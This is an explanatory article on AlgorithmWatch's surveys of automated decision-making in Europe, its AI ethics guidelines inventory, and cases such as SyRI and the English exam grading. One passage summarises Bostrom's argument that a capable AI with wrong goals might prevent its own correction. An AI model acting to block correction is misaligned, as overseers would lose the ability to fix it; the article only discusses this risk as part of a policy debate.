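# AlgorithmWatch's Automating Society reports and AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory

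## AlgorithmWatch and the first survey of automated decisions in Europe, 2019

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin that studies automated decision-making (ADM), the use of computer procedures to make or prepare decisions, wholly or partly. The procedure may be a fixed rule written by a person or a model that learned from data. Public bodies and companies in Europe use such procedures to assess taxes, score borrowers, sift job applicants and direct police patrols. AlgorithmWatch published two surveys of these systems, both titled *Automating Society*, in January 2019 and October 2020. In 2019 it also began an inventory of ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) by companies, governments and others. It later campaigned over the AI Act, the EU regulation adopted in 2024.

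### The organisation

Matthias Spielkamp, a journalist, co-founded AlgorithmWatch and is its executive director. The organisation dates from 2017 and is a German limited company with charitable status (gGmbH). According to its *Transparency & Governance reporting*, its shareholders are Spielkamp, Christina Elmer and Angela Müller, and it had 26 employees and interns in June 2026.

AlgorithmWatch got its money from private foundations and individual donors when it published its first survey, *Automating Society*, in 2019. By 2025, four funders each supplied more than a tenth of its budget: the German federal ministry for education and family affairs, the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator and the Schöpflin Stiftung. AlgorithmWatch lobbies the German government and discloses that it receives a substantial part of its income from it.

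AlgorithmWatch often combines research, journalism and advocacy in a single project. In 2018 it and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to donate their scores from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit-scoring company. Data journalists from Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the scores and found that some people had rather poor ratings even though SCHUFA held no negative information on them. In AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026), Spielkamp asks readers to become members and join a fight against "many Goliaths". AlgorithmWatch takes part in the debate it documents, and its surveys are best read with that in mind.

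### What counts as an ADM system

Brigitte Alfter, Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Spielkamp, who wrote the introduction to the 2019 report, used the term ADM although the debate around them was about AI. They found "AI" too vague to be useful and thought the word "intelligence" implied that machines have a human-like will. Their strongest reason seems to be practical. A simple points table can decide who gets a loan, and a debate about AI would leave it out.

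Automating Society defines automated decision-making (ADM) as a process in which someone delegates a decision, partially or completely, to another person or company, who then uses an automatically executed decision-making model to act. It adds that only the execution is delegated, not the decision itself, which fits poorly with the preceding sentence of the definition. An ADM system has four parts: the decision-making model, the algorithm that turns the model into code, the data, and the whole political and economic environment in which people buy and use the system. Cases from the country chapters show why the definition includes each part.

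A model for automating decisions has a definition of a good outcome built into it. Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, handles around forty benefits that affect one another, so anyone who automates its decisions must first decide which combination is "best" for a claimant. That could be the combination with the largest total payment or one that serves some other political or economic goal.

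Code can then fail to implement the model correctly. For the school year 2016/17, the Italian state assigned teachers to posts with a program that would not normally be called AI. It was supposed to give priority to teachers with higher scores, but it ignored the scores when processing preferences. A union estimated that at least 5,000 assignments were wrong, and engineers from two universities in Rome who examined the code found it full of bugs.

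The credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a Finnish man with a clean payment record. Its scoring system had marked him down on factors such as his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, and the company had never asked about his income. In April 2018 a Finnish tribunal prohibited the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine, noting that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A year later, Finland's data protection ombudsman also ordered the company to change how it handled personal data when assessing creditworthiness (European Data Protection Board, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, 2019).

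The definition is unusual in including the political environment. In England, about forty local authorities and fifteen regional health bodies used software from one company, Imosphere, to help set the sums that disabled and ill people receive for their care. Tom Wills, who wrote the British chapter, cites research that such systems could be used to cut spending. Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal that. Researchers have to ask who chose to automate and why, as the definition requires. AlgorithmWatch asked the same questions about SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

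This broad definition makes it hard to say what counts as one ADM system. If the setting is part of the system, then two councils that run identical software for different reasons have two different systems.

### How AlgorithmWatch made the survey

AlgorithmWatch produced the report with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and with a grant from the Open Society Foundations. It covers the EU level and twelve member states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, then still a member. Contributors who knew each country's language and politics addressed the same four questions: how society discusses automated decision-making, what regulation exists or is proposed, which bodies oversee it, and which systems are already in use.

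Contributors had about five days each, which ruled out investigative research and freedom of information requests. They also could not pursue the matter when a company or an authority refused to answer. When they doubted whether something was automated decision-making (ADM), they mostly included it. To show the role of European companies, they left out applications from outside the EU, although the editors knew that American firms dominated many of these markets.

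Methods also differed between chapters. Wills searched the EU's official procurement notices for "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", went through the results by hand and listed fourteen British examples, from controlling water networks to detecting migrants in lorries. He warned that the list was neither comprehensive nor representative.

A survey of this kind can show that systems exist and that they vary a great deal. That was enough for the editors' first aim, which was to show that Europe had its own examples, since European debate had relied on American ones such as risk scores in parole decisions. But nobody drew a sample, and the number of entries in a chapter depends on what one author could find in a week, so a comparison between countries would mean little. The survey also can't be used to estimate how often systems do harm, because contributors had no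 means of checking outcomes. AlgorithmWatch called it the first comprehensive study of automated decision-making in Europe in its launch notice, *Automating Society 2019* (2019), but the editors' description in the introduction, "explorative", is more accurate.

### The Finnish email profiles

The report opens with Digital Minds, a start-up that two Finnish psychologists founded in 2017. It offered employers personality profiles of job applicants. Applicants logged in with a Google or Microsoft account, which gave the software access to their email, and the company could also analyse their Twitter and Facebook accounts. The software tracked things like how active applicants were online and how they reacted to messages. Like an ordinary personality test, the resulting profile described whether someone was introverted or extroverted and whether they were attentive to detail. Digital Minds said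 nobody had objected.

The company defended itself on the grounds that applicants agreed to the analysis, as Finnish law required, and that its clients stored none of the data. Julia Velkova and Minna Ruckenstein, who wrote the Finnish chapter, pointed out that a person who needs a job may not feel able to refuse. If so, the absence of refusals does not show that applicants consented freely, since people who felt they had no choice would also have agreed.

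The editors then imagined a better version of the service. In this version, sound research shows that emails are harder to fake than questionnaires, where people tend to give the answers they think will please. The software does not keep the emails, no human reads them, and a trusted third party has audited all this. Applicants learn how the profiling works and may fill in a questionnaire instead. The editors asked whether the practice would then be acceptable but declined to give their own answer.

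In late 2018, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist who worked on the report, alerted the Finnish data protection ombudsman, Reijo Aarnio, to Digital Minds. In May 2019 Aarnio told the public broadcaster Yle that he suspected a breach of the *Act on the Protection of Privacy in Working Life* (2004). He doubted that the applicants' consent was valid, and said that the secrecy of correspondence protects emails as it does letters. Digital Minds closed shortly after the broadcast. AlgorithmWatch's *Controversial service that ranked job seekers based on personal emails folds* reports Aarnio's suspicions but no formal decision.

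A later Finnish case suggests how a decision might have gone. In May 2020 the ombudsman's sanctions board fined another company €12,500 for asking applicants and employees about matters such as religion, health, pregnancy and family. The EDPB's *Finnish DPA imposed three administrative fines for data protection violations* explains that Finnish employers may process only the data they need for the employment relationship. The law firm DLA Piper, in a Finnish-language digest of the ombudsman's decisions from May 2018 to May 2020, adds that consent cannot override this rule. At least in Finland, then, the editors' thought experiment seems to have focused on the wrong question. The audit, deletion and free choice it imagines make consent more genuine or the data safer, but they don't show that an employer needs to search a private inbox.

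The affair also gave a mixed picture of the survey's method. Velkova and Ruckenstein reported that Digital Minds had between 10 and 20 corporate clients. Yle found that fewer than ten job seekers had ever used the email service, and the co-founder Juho Toivola explained that he had been describing a "proof of concept". The analysis ran on a standard IBM product, so the report's leading European example depended on American technology. These facts emerged only after a complaint and enquiries by the broadcaster. The company no longer exists, but Parviainen (2026), in *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Turku, still judges the protection of job applicants inadequate.

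### Traffic fines in France, treatment in Italy

Kayser-Bril's entry on French traffic offences describes a system that grew from about 50 automatic speed cameras in 2003 to some 4,500 by the time of the report. The cameras recorded over 17 million offences a year and probably brought in a little more than €1 billion. Since September 2017, French law has required public bodies to disclose when they used an algorithm in a decision and to release its rules on request. Kayser-Bril found no mention of compliance in the annual report of ANTAI, the agency in charge of the fines, and ANTAI did not answer his question. The chapter's title page turns this into the claim that ANTAI "ignores legal requirements" to disclose its algorithms. That may be true, but ANTAI's silence does not prove it. A formal request for the rules would have been the obvious test, but the report's design left no time for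 one.

The introduction similarly overstates the Italian case, listing the allocation of treatment to patients in the public health system among its examples of how far ADM has already spread. Fabio Chiusi's chapter describes a system still awaiting trials in five regions. The Università Cattolica in Milan had designed it, with a contribution from the drug company Merck, to help health institutions choose effective treatments while making the best use of public money. Chiusi does not discuss what interest a drug company might have in such software, though AlgorithmWatch's definition of a system seems to require considering that question.

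### The recommendations and the limits of Article 22

Most of the ten recommendations AlgorithmWatch drew from the survey were about building capacity, and none was to ban a particular use. AlgorithmWatch said public administrations should learn enough to supervise the systems they buy, oversight bodies should have people who can examine a model for bias, and governments that claim to consult civil society should include civil liberties groups. It also called for educating citizens, citing as a model a free Finnish online course on AI with almost 100,000 participants. It wanted attention to focus on high-stakes uses, arguing that software that predicts the behaviour of voters, suspects or children needs democratic control, while software that predicts faults on a yoghurt production line is of little concern.

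The most substantial recommendation is to stop looking to data protection law alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Kristina Penner, in the EU chapter, sets out three conditions that must all hold:

- the decision is fully automated;
- it rests on personal data;
- it has legal effects for the person, or effects of similar weight.

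Even then there are exceptions, such as explicit consent. Penner thought it highly probable that the GDPR's rules on ADM would apply only "in the rarest of cases", because most systems prepare a decision that a human formally makes. Digital Minds used this defence, saying that it only automated an assessment and left the hiring to employers.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on the score. A company that supplies only a score can therefore fall under the article even if a person at the lender makes the final decision. The other two conditions still apply.

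The GDPR and anti-discrimination law protect individuals, so they may not cover harm that predictive policing does to a neighbourhood's residents as a group. In 2016, a police force on the Belgian coast began using software to forecast which neighbourhoods are likely to see burglaries, and it sends officers there. Such forecasts can use only the places and times of past crimes, without personal data, in which case the GDPR does not apply. AlgorithmWatch argued that if patrols gradually concentrate on one district, no individual suffers discrimination either, so anti-discrimination law is "of no help".

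The first half of the argument is sound, even understated. The GDPR does not govern police work against crime. A separate directive does, and although it has its own restriction on automated decisions, it too covers only personal data. The second half goes too far. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters out of reach throughout a mainly Roma district. The court held that this could be ethnic discrimination, and that a resident who was not Roma could complain of it. European law can therefore recognise discrimination against a neighbourhood. But the directive behind that ruling deals with fields such as employment and services, and it is doubtful whether it extends to police patrols. AlgorithmWatch was right that there is a gap, but the gap is more in which activities the law covers than in how it understands discrimination.

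### Present systems and future ones

AlgorithmWatch also advised limiting debate about AI to "current or imminent developments". It wrote that discussion of artificial general intelligence (a system as capable as a person at most tasks) and superintelligence (one far more capable) rested on "mere speculation" and distracted from how to deal with existing systems.

In 2018 there was a fair case for this. The Finnish borrower had a documented grievance, and nobody could point to a similar one involving superintelligence. Expertise was also scarce, and even some large member states had few civil society groups that understood ADM. Speculation also took up official time. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested a future legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, and around 285 experts and public figures signed a letter calling the idea misguided.

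The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued the opposing view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that people must work out how to control such a system before anyone builds it, since a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals might prevent any later correction. This argument requires only some real chance that the system will arrive, safeguards that take a long time to develop, and a failure that nobody can undo, so it does not depend on a predicted date. The lack of examples so far does not rebut it, because there would be none before the system existed.

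The survey's findings lend some support to the point about lead times. France's duty to disclose public algorithms took effect fourteen years after the first automatic speed cameras, and a year later journalists could not find a single case in which anyone had applied it. If law can lag that far behind technology, waiting for more powerful systems to arrive before legislating looks like a poor plan. The two concerns also may not have to compete for attention. Penner praised a 2017 opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, as precise and in-depth, and that opinion lists superintelligence among its policy challenges alongside privacy, work and inequality.

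By late 2026, the factual premise of the advice no longer holds. General-purpose models do skilled work in many fields, act as agents for long stretches with little supervision, and produce original research. These developments are current, and more capable models are imminent in the ordinary sense of the word, so AlgorithmWatch's rule now allows much of the debate it once excluded. The rule's weakness was that it gave no way to judge what is imminent. The part about what to discuss has held up better, since a crude scoring rule can still keep someone from getting a loan however capable the best models become.

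AlgorithmWatch's recent lobbying on the German law to implement the AI Act focuses on current uses of AI. In its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026), the organization asks for an AI supervisory authority that ordinary people can easily reach and a national ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. Both demands are compatible with preparing for more capable systems, and an authority with technical expertise would be useful for current and future systems alike.

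## The inventory of AI ethics guidelines, 2019 to 2024

AlgorithmWatch surveyed which systems were in use and also began to collect what companies, governments and others promised about them. Its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* opened in April 2019 as a public list of documents, other than laws, that set out principles for developing or using AI or automated decision-making. The inventory's main finding was that very few of these documents included any means of enforcement. The finding holds up, although the data behind it are quite rough.

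### Why guidelines multiplied

In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) studied 200 AI ethics guidelines and found that nearly a third dated from 2018 alone and almost two thirds from 2017 to 2019. They link the boom to a run of scandals. In 2016 reporters showed that COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. Companies facing calls for regulation responded by writing their own rules.

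Governments reacted by appointing committees, which wrote reports. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, list expert groups at the European Commission, the OECD, the Singapore government and the British House of Lords. They add that issuers had an interest in shaping the ethics of AI to suit their own priorities. These explanations are plausible but untested. Commercial use of machine learning was growing quickly in the same years and would probably have led to some of these documents without any scandal.

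### The first findings, 2019

AlgorithmWatch looked for documents itself and invited the public to submit others through an online form. It assumed that it had missed many, either because its staff could not read the language or because the issuer had not publicised the text. It declined to offer a full analysis, noting that one document from the engineers' association IEEE ran to 290 pages.

AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that all the frameworks had similar principles on transparency, equality, accountability and safety. Most were bare statements, such as a promise to keep data sets free of bias, and few frameworks explained how to carry them out. Only three or four indicated any oversight or enforcement. All but about ten of the dated documents were from 2018 or 2019.

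The finding about dates seems partly due to where AlgorithmWatch looked first. Its later list has 35 entries that it dates to 2017 or earlier, so the boom was real but less sudden than it appeared in 2019.

AlgorithmWatch saw some value in the guidelines, because employees, campaigners and academics can hold an organisation to a public promise. But it argued that if the organisation sets up no governance mechanism, outsiders may assume the promise is "mere window-dressing" until the organisation proves otherwise.

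### Three classes of guideline

Leonard Haas and Sebastian Gießler revised the inventory in April 2020. They sorted the documents into three classes according to whether the issuer had the means to ensure compliance. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) defines these classes on its background page.

A binding agreement comes from an organisation that can penalise breaches, such as the Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments must follow. A company's guideline also counts as binding if people can report breaches to an ethics board or ombudsperson that can at least question the company's decision. This is a low bar, since a board can question a decision without changing it.

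In a voluntary commitment, someone agrees to follow clear rules, but the document does not specify consequences for breaking them. Examples are the software company SAP's guiding principles and a Hippocratic oath for data scientists from the French group Data for Good. A recommendation is addressed to others, or asks for measures that the issuer cannot carry out itself. In the Toronto Declaration, for instance, Amnesty International and Access Now call on states and companies to prevent discrimination by machine learning systems.

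The classes measure means of compliance, not ethical quality, according to the background page, so a foolish rule with penalties attached would still count as binding. Haas and Gießler also excluded adopted laws, because laws are binding by definition and would make the classes redundant. This choice is reasonable, but it meant that binding documents were always likely to be rare in the inventory.

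*In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only ten of more than 160 documents had practical enforcement mechanisms. Most documents came from Europe and the United States, and few from the global South. Companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, while state bodies mainly made recommendations. The archived list shows the same pattern, with voluntary commitments making up 20 of its 38 private-sector entries and recommendations making up 34 of its 40 government entries.

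They wrote that the IEEE's guidelines largely fail because Facebook, Google and Twitter do not implement them. This claim was weaker because they offered no evidence about what those companies did.

### Checking the counts

The inventory's website gives the number of guidelines as 173 on its background page and 167 on its home page. AlgorithmWatch's archived list also has 167 in its heading but only 157 entries: 8 binding agreements, 41 voluntary commitments and 108 recommendations. The site has no explanation for the gap, and some entries may fail to display.

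Three documents appear twice:

- the Internet Society's policy paper on machine learning;
- the report on French AI strategy by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani;
- a paper on gender inclusion, once under the women's group W20 and once under the Web Foundation.

That leaves 154 distinct documents. A few of these, such as a *New York Times* article and a research agenda from the University of Oxford, are not really guidelines. Some dates are also wrong. For example, the inventory dates a UNESCO report on robot ethics to 2010, but it came out in 2017.

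The label "binding" is the least reliable part of the inventory. It is applied, for example, to Google's external advisory council. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced the council for Google on 26 March 2019 and described its role as offering "diverse perspectives to inform our work". It was due to meet four times that year. One of its eight members quit within days, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, and Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. A year later, the inventory still listed this purely advisory body as a binding agreement. Another "binding" entry, from Canada's National Research Council, is titled "Advisory Statement". A third is White House guidance on regulating AI, which was still a draft in April 2020.

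The inventory may also contain errors in the other direction. It classifies Google's AI principles as a voluntary commitment, yet Walker mentioned an "internal governance structure and processes" for implementing them. If those processes had real power, the principles would meet the inventory's definition of binding. Outsiders can't easily tell, so the classifications reflect what issuers disclosed about enforcement as much as the enforcement they had.

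None of this overturns the main finding. Even if all ten missing entries were binding, the total would be 18 out of 167, or about 11 per cent, and correcting the doubtful labels would lower the figure. The choice of which entries to count matters more. A charity can't be expected to enforce its demands on a government, so including the 108 recommendations makes enforcement look rarer than it was where it was possible. Among the 49 entries in the other two classes, eight are binding, or about one in six. That share is still low, but it seems a fairer measure of how seriously organisations took their own rules.

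The geographical finding also holds, with a qualification. By the inventory's labels, 114 of the 157 entries come from Europe or the United States. India and South Africa have one each, and Latin America has none. But 17 entries come from Germany, compared with three of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found. AlgorithmWatch is based in Berlin and had German contributors, so it was bound to hear of more German guidelines, and presumably of fewer from places where it had no contacts.

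### Similar words, different meanings

Jobin and colleagues used a more systematic method. They searched four existing web collections, ran six phrases through Google and read up to the 200th result for each, then followed references from the documents they found. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and continued searching until 23 April 2019. Two researchers coded the 84 resulting documents and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity appeared in six. No principle appeared in all 84, so AlgorithmWatch's statement that all frameworks included similar principles was too strong.

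To get a bigger sample, Corrêa and colleagues combined the 167 documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory with 90 from another collection, Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, removed duplicates and searched the web for more. Ten researchers divided up the reading, and one person then reviewed all 200 documents for consistency. The most common principles were much the same as in the earlier study. Guidance without legal force appeared in 98 per cent of the documents, and 4.5 per cent proposed legally binding rules (some did both). Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules.

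These studies share material, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Jobin and colleagues did not use the inventory, which opened just as they were finishing, and they wrote that no unified database existed. AlgorithmWatch probably added their list to its own. The inventory's entry for an Italian government paper has the same spelling mistake in its title as their list, "intelligenzia" for "intelligenza", and one entry in each of the three duplicate pairs also matches their wording. Corrêa and colleagues then built on the combined inventory. Germany makes up a tenth of their sample as well, a share they may have inherited from AlgorithmWatch.

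Counting principles also reveals little about whether the issuers agree. Jobin and colleagues found that documents calling for transparency differed over what to disclose: source code, the use of data, the limits of a system, or who is responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to ask for audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. An audit lets an outsider check the company, whereas a technical solution may leave the company to check itself. Principles can also conflict. Collecting more data about more people may reduce bias in a model but makes it harder to give individuals control over their data.

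Corrêa and colleagues give a similar example about putting people first. One document calls for technology that benefits "the people", apparently everyone, while IBM's guide tells designers to follow the norms and values of their "user group". The users of a system that screens welfare claims are the officials, not the claimants, so a designer could satisfy IBM's version while ignoring the people most affected.

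Only 2 per cent of the AI ethics documents that Corrêa and colleagues studied included practical tools for implementing their principles.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Ethics washing is the charge that companies or governments use ethical commitments to deflect criticism or binding regulation. Its best-known target in Europe was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of 52 experts wrote for the European Commission and published in April 2019. In the article *No red lines*, which AlgorithmWatch republished in English, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members of the group from companies or their lobby associations, ten from consumer protection and civil rights organisations, and four ethics experts.

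The group first asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning uses that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and the final text refers instead to "tensions" to weigh up. A section on long-term risks was also removed after two academic members threatened to withdraw over it, so industry pressure does not explain every cut. All that remained of the section was a footnote recording that many members thought superintelligence unrealistic.

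Metzinger, who worked on the guidelines, accused companies of prolonging the ethical debate to delay laws. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces extracts from his article, in which he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of but still the best in the world on the subject.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics washing was on the rise but objected to some critics' "ethics bashing", by which she meant reducing ethics to things like company ethics boards and self-regulation schemes, then dismissing moral philosophy along with them. She argued that moral philosophy is a way of evaluating competing policies, including the policy of leaving companies to regulate themselves. This seems right, but a guideline can be empty even if moral philosophy is useful. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing,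 and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, puts some of the blame for ethics washing on conventional ethics, with its focus on principles, dilemmas and theory.

Gießler and Haas defended guidelines more directly in an essay on the inventory's background page, arguing that such documents influence which research projects go ahead and what people expect of a technology. Their example was algorithmic bias, which companies and institutions had come to discuss almost by default when introducing AI systems. They did not show that guidelines caused this, and the COMPAS affair would explain it at least as well. The essay also fits poorly with their article of the same month, in which they asked whether unenforceable guidelines might do more harm than having none.

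The later history of the EU guidelines is better evidence for their view. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission traced its preparatory work to the appointment of the expert group in 2018. The final law refers to the guidelines by name, and its *Recital 27* lists the group's seven principles, from human oversight to accountability, and makes them a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Recitals explain a law but create no duties, so this influence is modest. The Act also banned some social scoring and restricted live facial recognition by the police. These rules restored part of what Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted, though others had campaigned for them too.

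In 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts in its White Paper on AI, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The group's guidelines called for trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, but Smuha (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, notes that the guidelines did not address the "lawful" part, which the Commission's proposal for the Act then took up.

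Metzinger's suspicion about delay had some basis, since the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time. But the Commission proposed a law two years after the guidelines appeared, so in this case they did not replace regulation. It would be a mistake to generalise from this to company guidelines, because the Commission could turn its experts' principles into a legislative proposal, whereas there is usually no outside body ready to make a company's principles binding.

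### Closure and later research

AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. It said it had built the inventory from its own resources without dedicated funding, could no longer maintain it, and had failed to crowdsource the work. The collection had stopped growing long before. The inventory's home page gives April 2020 as the date of the last update, and no entry has a later date. The list therefore contains no guidelines from the period when chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use.

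The inventory has no direct successor that covers all kinds of issuer and stays up to date. Corrêa and colleagues released their 200 documents as an open database, but that too is a fixed sample. For companies, the closest equivalent is the AI Company Data Initiative, the source for Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). It covers public disclosures by 2,972 companies, only 13 per cent of which align their AI strategy with a formal framework, according to a summary in Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*. Fowler's *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of companies with an AI strategy include principles such as safety or trustworthiness. Yet Fowler's *The human cost of the AI governance gap* reports that 76 per cent of companies that publish a strategy show no evidence of a policy for checking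 the quality of training data. These figures have the same weakness as the inventory's classes, because a company may have a policy that it does not publish.

Research inside organisations gives more direct evidence of what they do. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) drew on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics and concluded that many companies had released principles but relatively few had made lasting changes. The Institute of Business Ethics, whose own guideline is in the inventory, and the training company Acteon interviewed senior leaders and found that organisations may not notice the gap between their principles and what their staff do (Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026)). Baldwin's *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025) surveyed 414 people in AI roles across 43 countries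 and found that their familiarity with AI ethics principles varied.

Interviews and surveys like these can't establish what effect a guideline has, because they don't compare similar people with and without one. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill made that comparison in an experiment. They gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas from their field. Telling some participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics made no observable difference to their answers. The dilemmas were hypothetical and the code was not specific to AI. The experiment also tested only the effect of having the code in mind, so it doesn't show whether a guideline with a working complaints procedure would do better.

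## The second survey and its cases, 2020

AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung published a second survey on 28 October 2020, six months after the last update of the guidelines inventory. *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, Fischer et al., 2020) added Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland to the original twelve countries and gathered more than 100 cases. Each country chapter now pairs its catalogue of systems with a reported story, some of which involved the investigative work that the first survey had ruled out. In its project description, *Automating Society Report*, AlgorithmWatch aimed to focus on the public sector and to show the opportunities of ADM where possible. The editors therefore looked for good examples as well as bad ones, but wrote that they found very few convincing good ones.

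*Automated decision-making systems in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiusi, Fischer and Spielkamp, 2020), a 34-page "preview report", came out in August 2020. It argued that governments were treating a public health problem as something technology could fix, with little evidence that the new systems worked. *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Mileszyk and Tarkowski, 2020) describes one of the more intrusive examples, a mandatory Polish app launched on 19 March that used location data, time-stamped photos and face recognition to check on people in home quarantine.

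### The English exam grades

When the British government cancelled the summer exams of 2020, teachers in England estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a model to predict how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject, based on the school's results in earlier years and adjusted for the current pupils' past attainment. Ofqual assigned these grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, and used the teachers' estimates only where few pupils took the subject. An excellent pupil at a school with a poor record was therefore likely to be graded down. Private schools gained because they had better past results and more small classes.

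Nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades issued on 13 August in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were lower than teachers' estimates, according to official figures cited in *United Kingdom* (Wills and Chiusi, 2020). Students protested in Parliament Square and outside the education department, and within days the government dropped the grading algorithm and used the teachers' grades.

The 40 per cent is the share of grades that were lowered, not an error rate. Ofqual had pointed to research showing that teachers tend to be optimistic, so some of the lowered grades were probably closer than the teachers' grades to what the pupils would have achieved. Because no exam took place, nobody can say which ones.

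Ofqual's former chair, Roger Taylor, later argued that the algorithm was unbiased and performed its set task, but that the task was unfair (CPP's *Is the algorithm working for us?* summarises the paper). He seems right about the task, because the government wanted national results in line with earlier years, and any model that achieved this without exams would have given some pupils grades they had no chance to influence. His claim that the algorithm was unbiased is more doubtful. George Constantinides, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, criticised the adjustment for past attainment, which he thought likely to penalise schools that are good at narrowing gaps between pupils (Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report*).

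Wills and Chiusi also describe a wider effect of the exam affair, citing a *Guardian* report that about 20 councils had stopped using an algorithm to flag benefit claims as high-risk. But their chapter shows that several councils had given up such tools by 2019. North Tyneside found that the extra checks gave no reason to reject claims and only delayed valid ones. The exam affair may have sped up a change that had already begun.

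### SyRI

The Dutch government had used SyRI (System Risk Indication) since 2014 to look for benefit and tax fraud. Two agencies would ask the social affairs ministry to analyse a neighbourhood. The system replaced residents' names with identifiers, linked their records on matters such as work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged unlikely combinations, such as a claim for a single person's benefit together with low water use. Low water use might mean that the claimant lived with someone else, or that the meter was broken. The ministry then removed false positives, and the agency had to investigate each remaining person before it could impose a penalty.

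Most residents did not know that the government was analysing them, and the government kept the risk models secret. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that SyRI mainly covered low-income neighbourhoods. Five municipalities asked for analyses, but only two projects went ahead, and the newspaper *De Volkskrant* found in 2019 that neither had detected a new case of fraud. In Rotterdam, SyRI picked out 1,263 addresses, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*.

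A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ordered an immediate halt to SyRI because its legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Article 8 requires a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion into private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the legislation was too opaque to verify and lacked sufficient safeguards. Ó Fathaigh and Appelman (2020), in *Netherlands*, highlight the court's statement that governments have a "special responsibility" when they introduce such technologies.

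The ruling did not ban all profiling of claimants, and a more transparent law with stronger safeguards might pass the same test. In April 2020 the government introduced a data-sharing bill that opponents immediately called "Super SyRI", and the Dutch parliament passed an amended version in 2024. Relying on Article 8 also let the judges avoid deciding whether a risk flag counts as a fully automated decision under the GDPR.

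### Trelleborg and Gladsaxe

In 2017, Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 40,000 people, began letting software decide on applications for financial aid. A caseworker meets each first-time applicant. After that, people must reapply every month. If they reapply online, the software compares their income and expenses with the previous month's, checks them against records from seven agencies, and accepts or refuses the application. If circumstances have changed significantly, it passes the case to a person. The software handled about one in three reapplications, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation*, and answered in under a minute, while staff had sometimes needed two days.

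The municipality said its payments also fell after it introduced the software and reassigned staff. That could mean more claimants found work, or that fewer people in need got help. When another town, Kungsbacka, adopted the wider Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, although it had not fully automated any decisions by early 2020.

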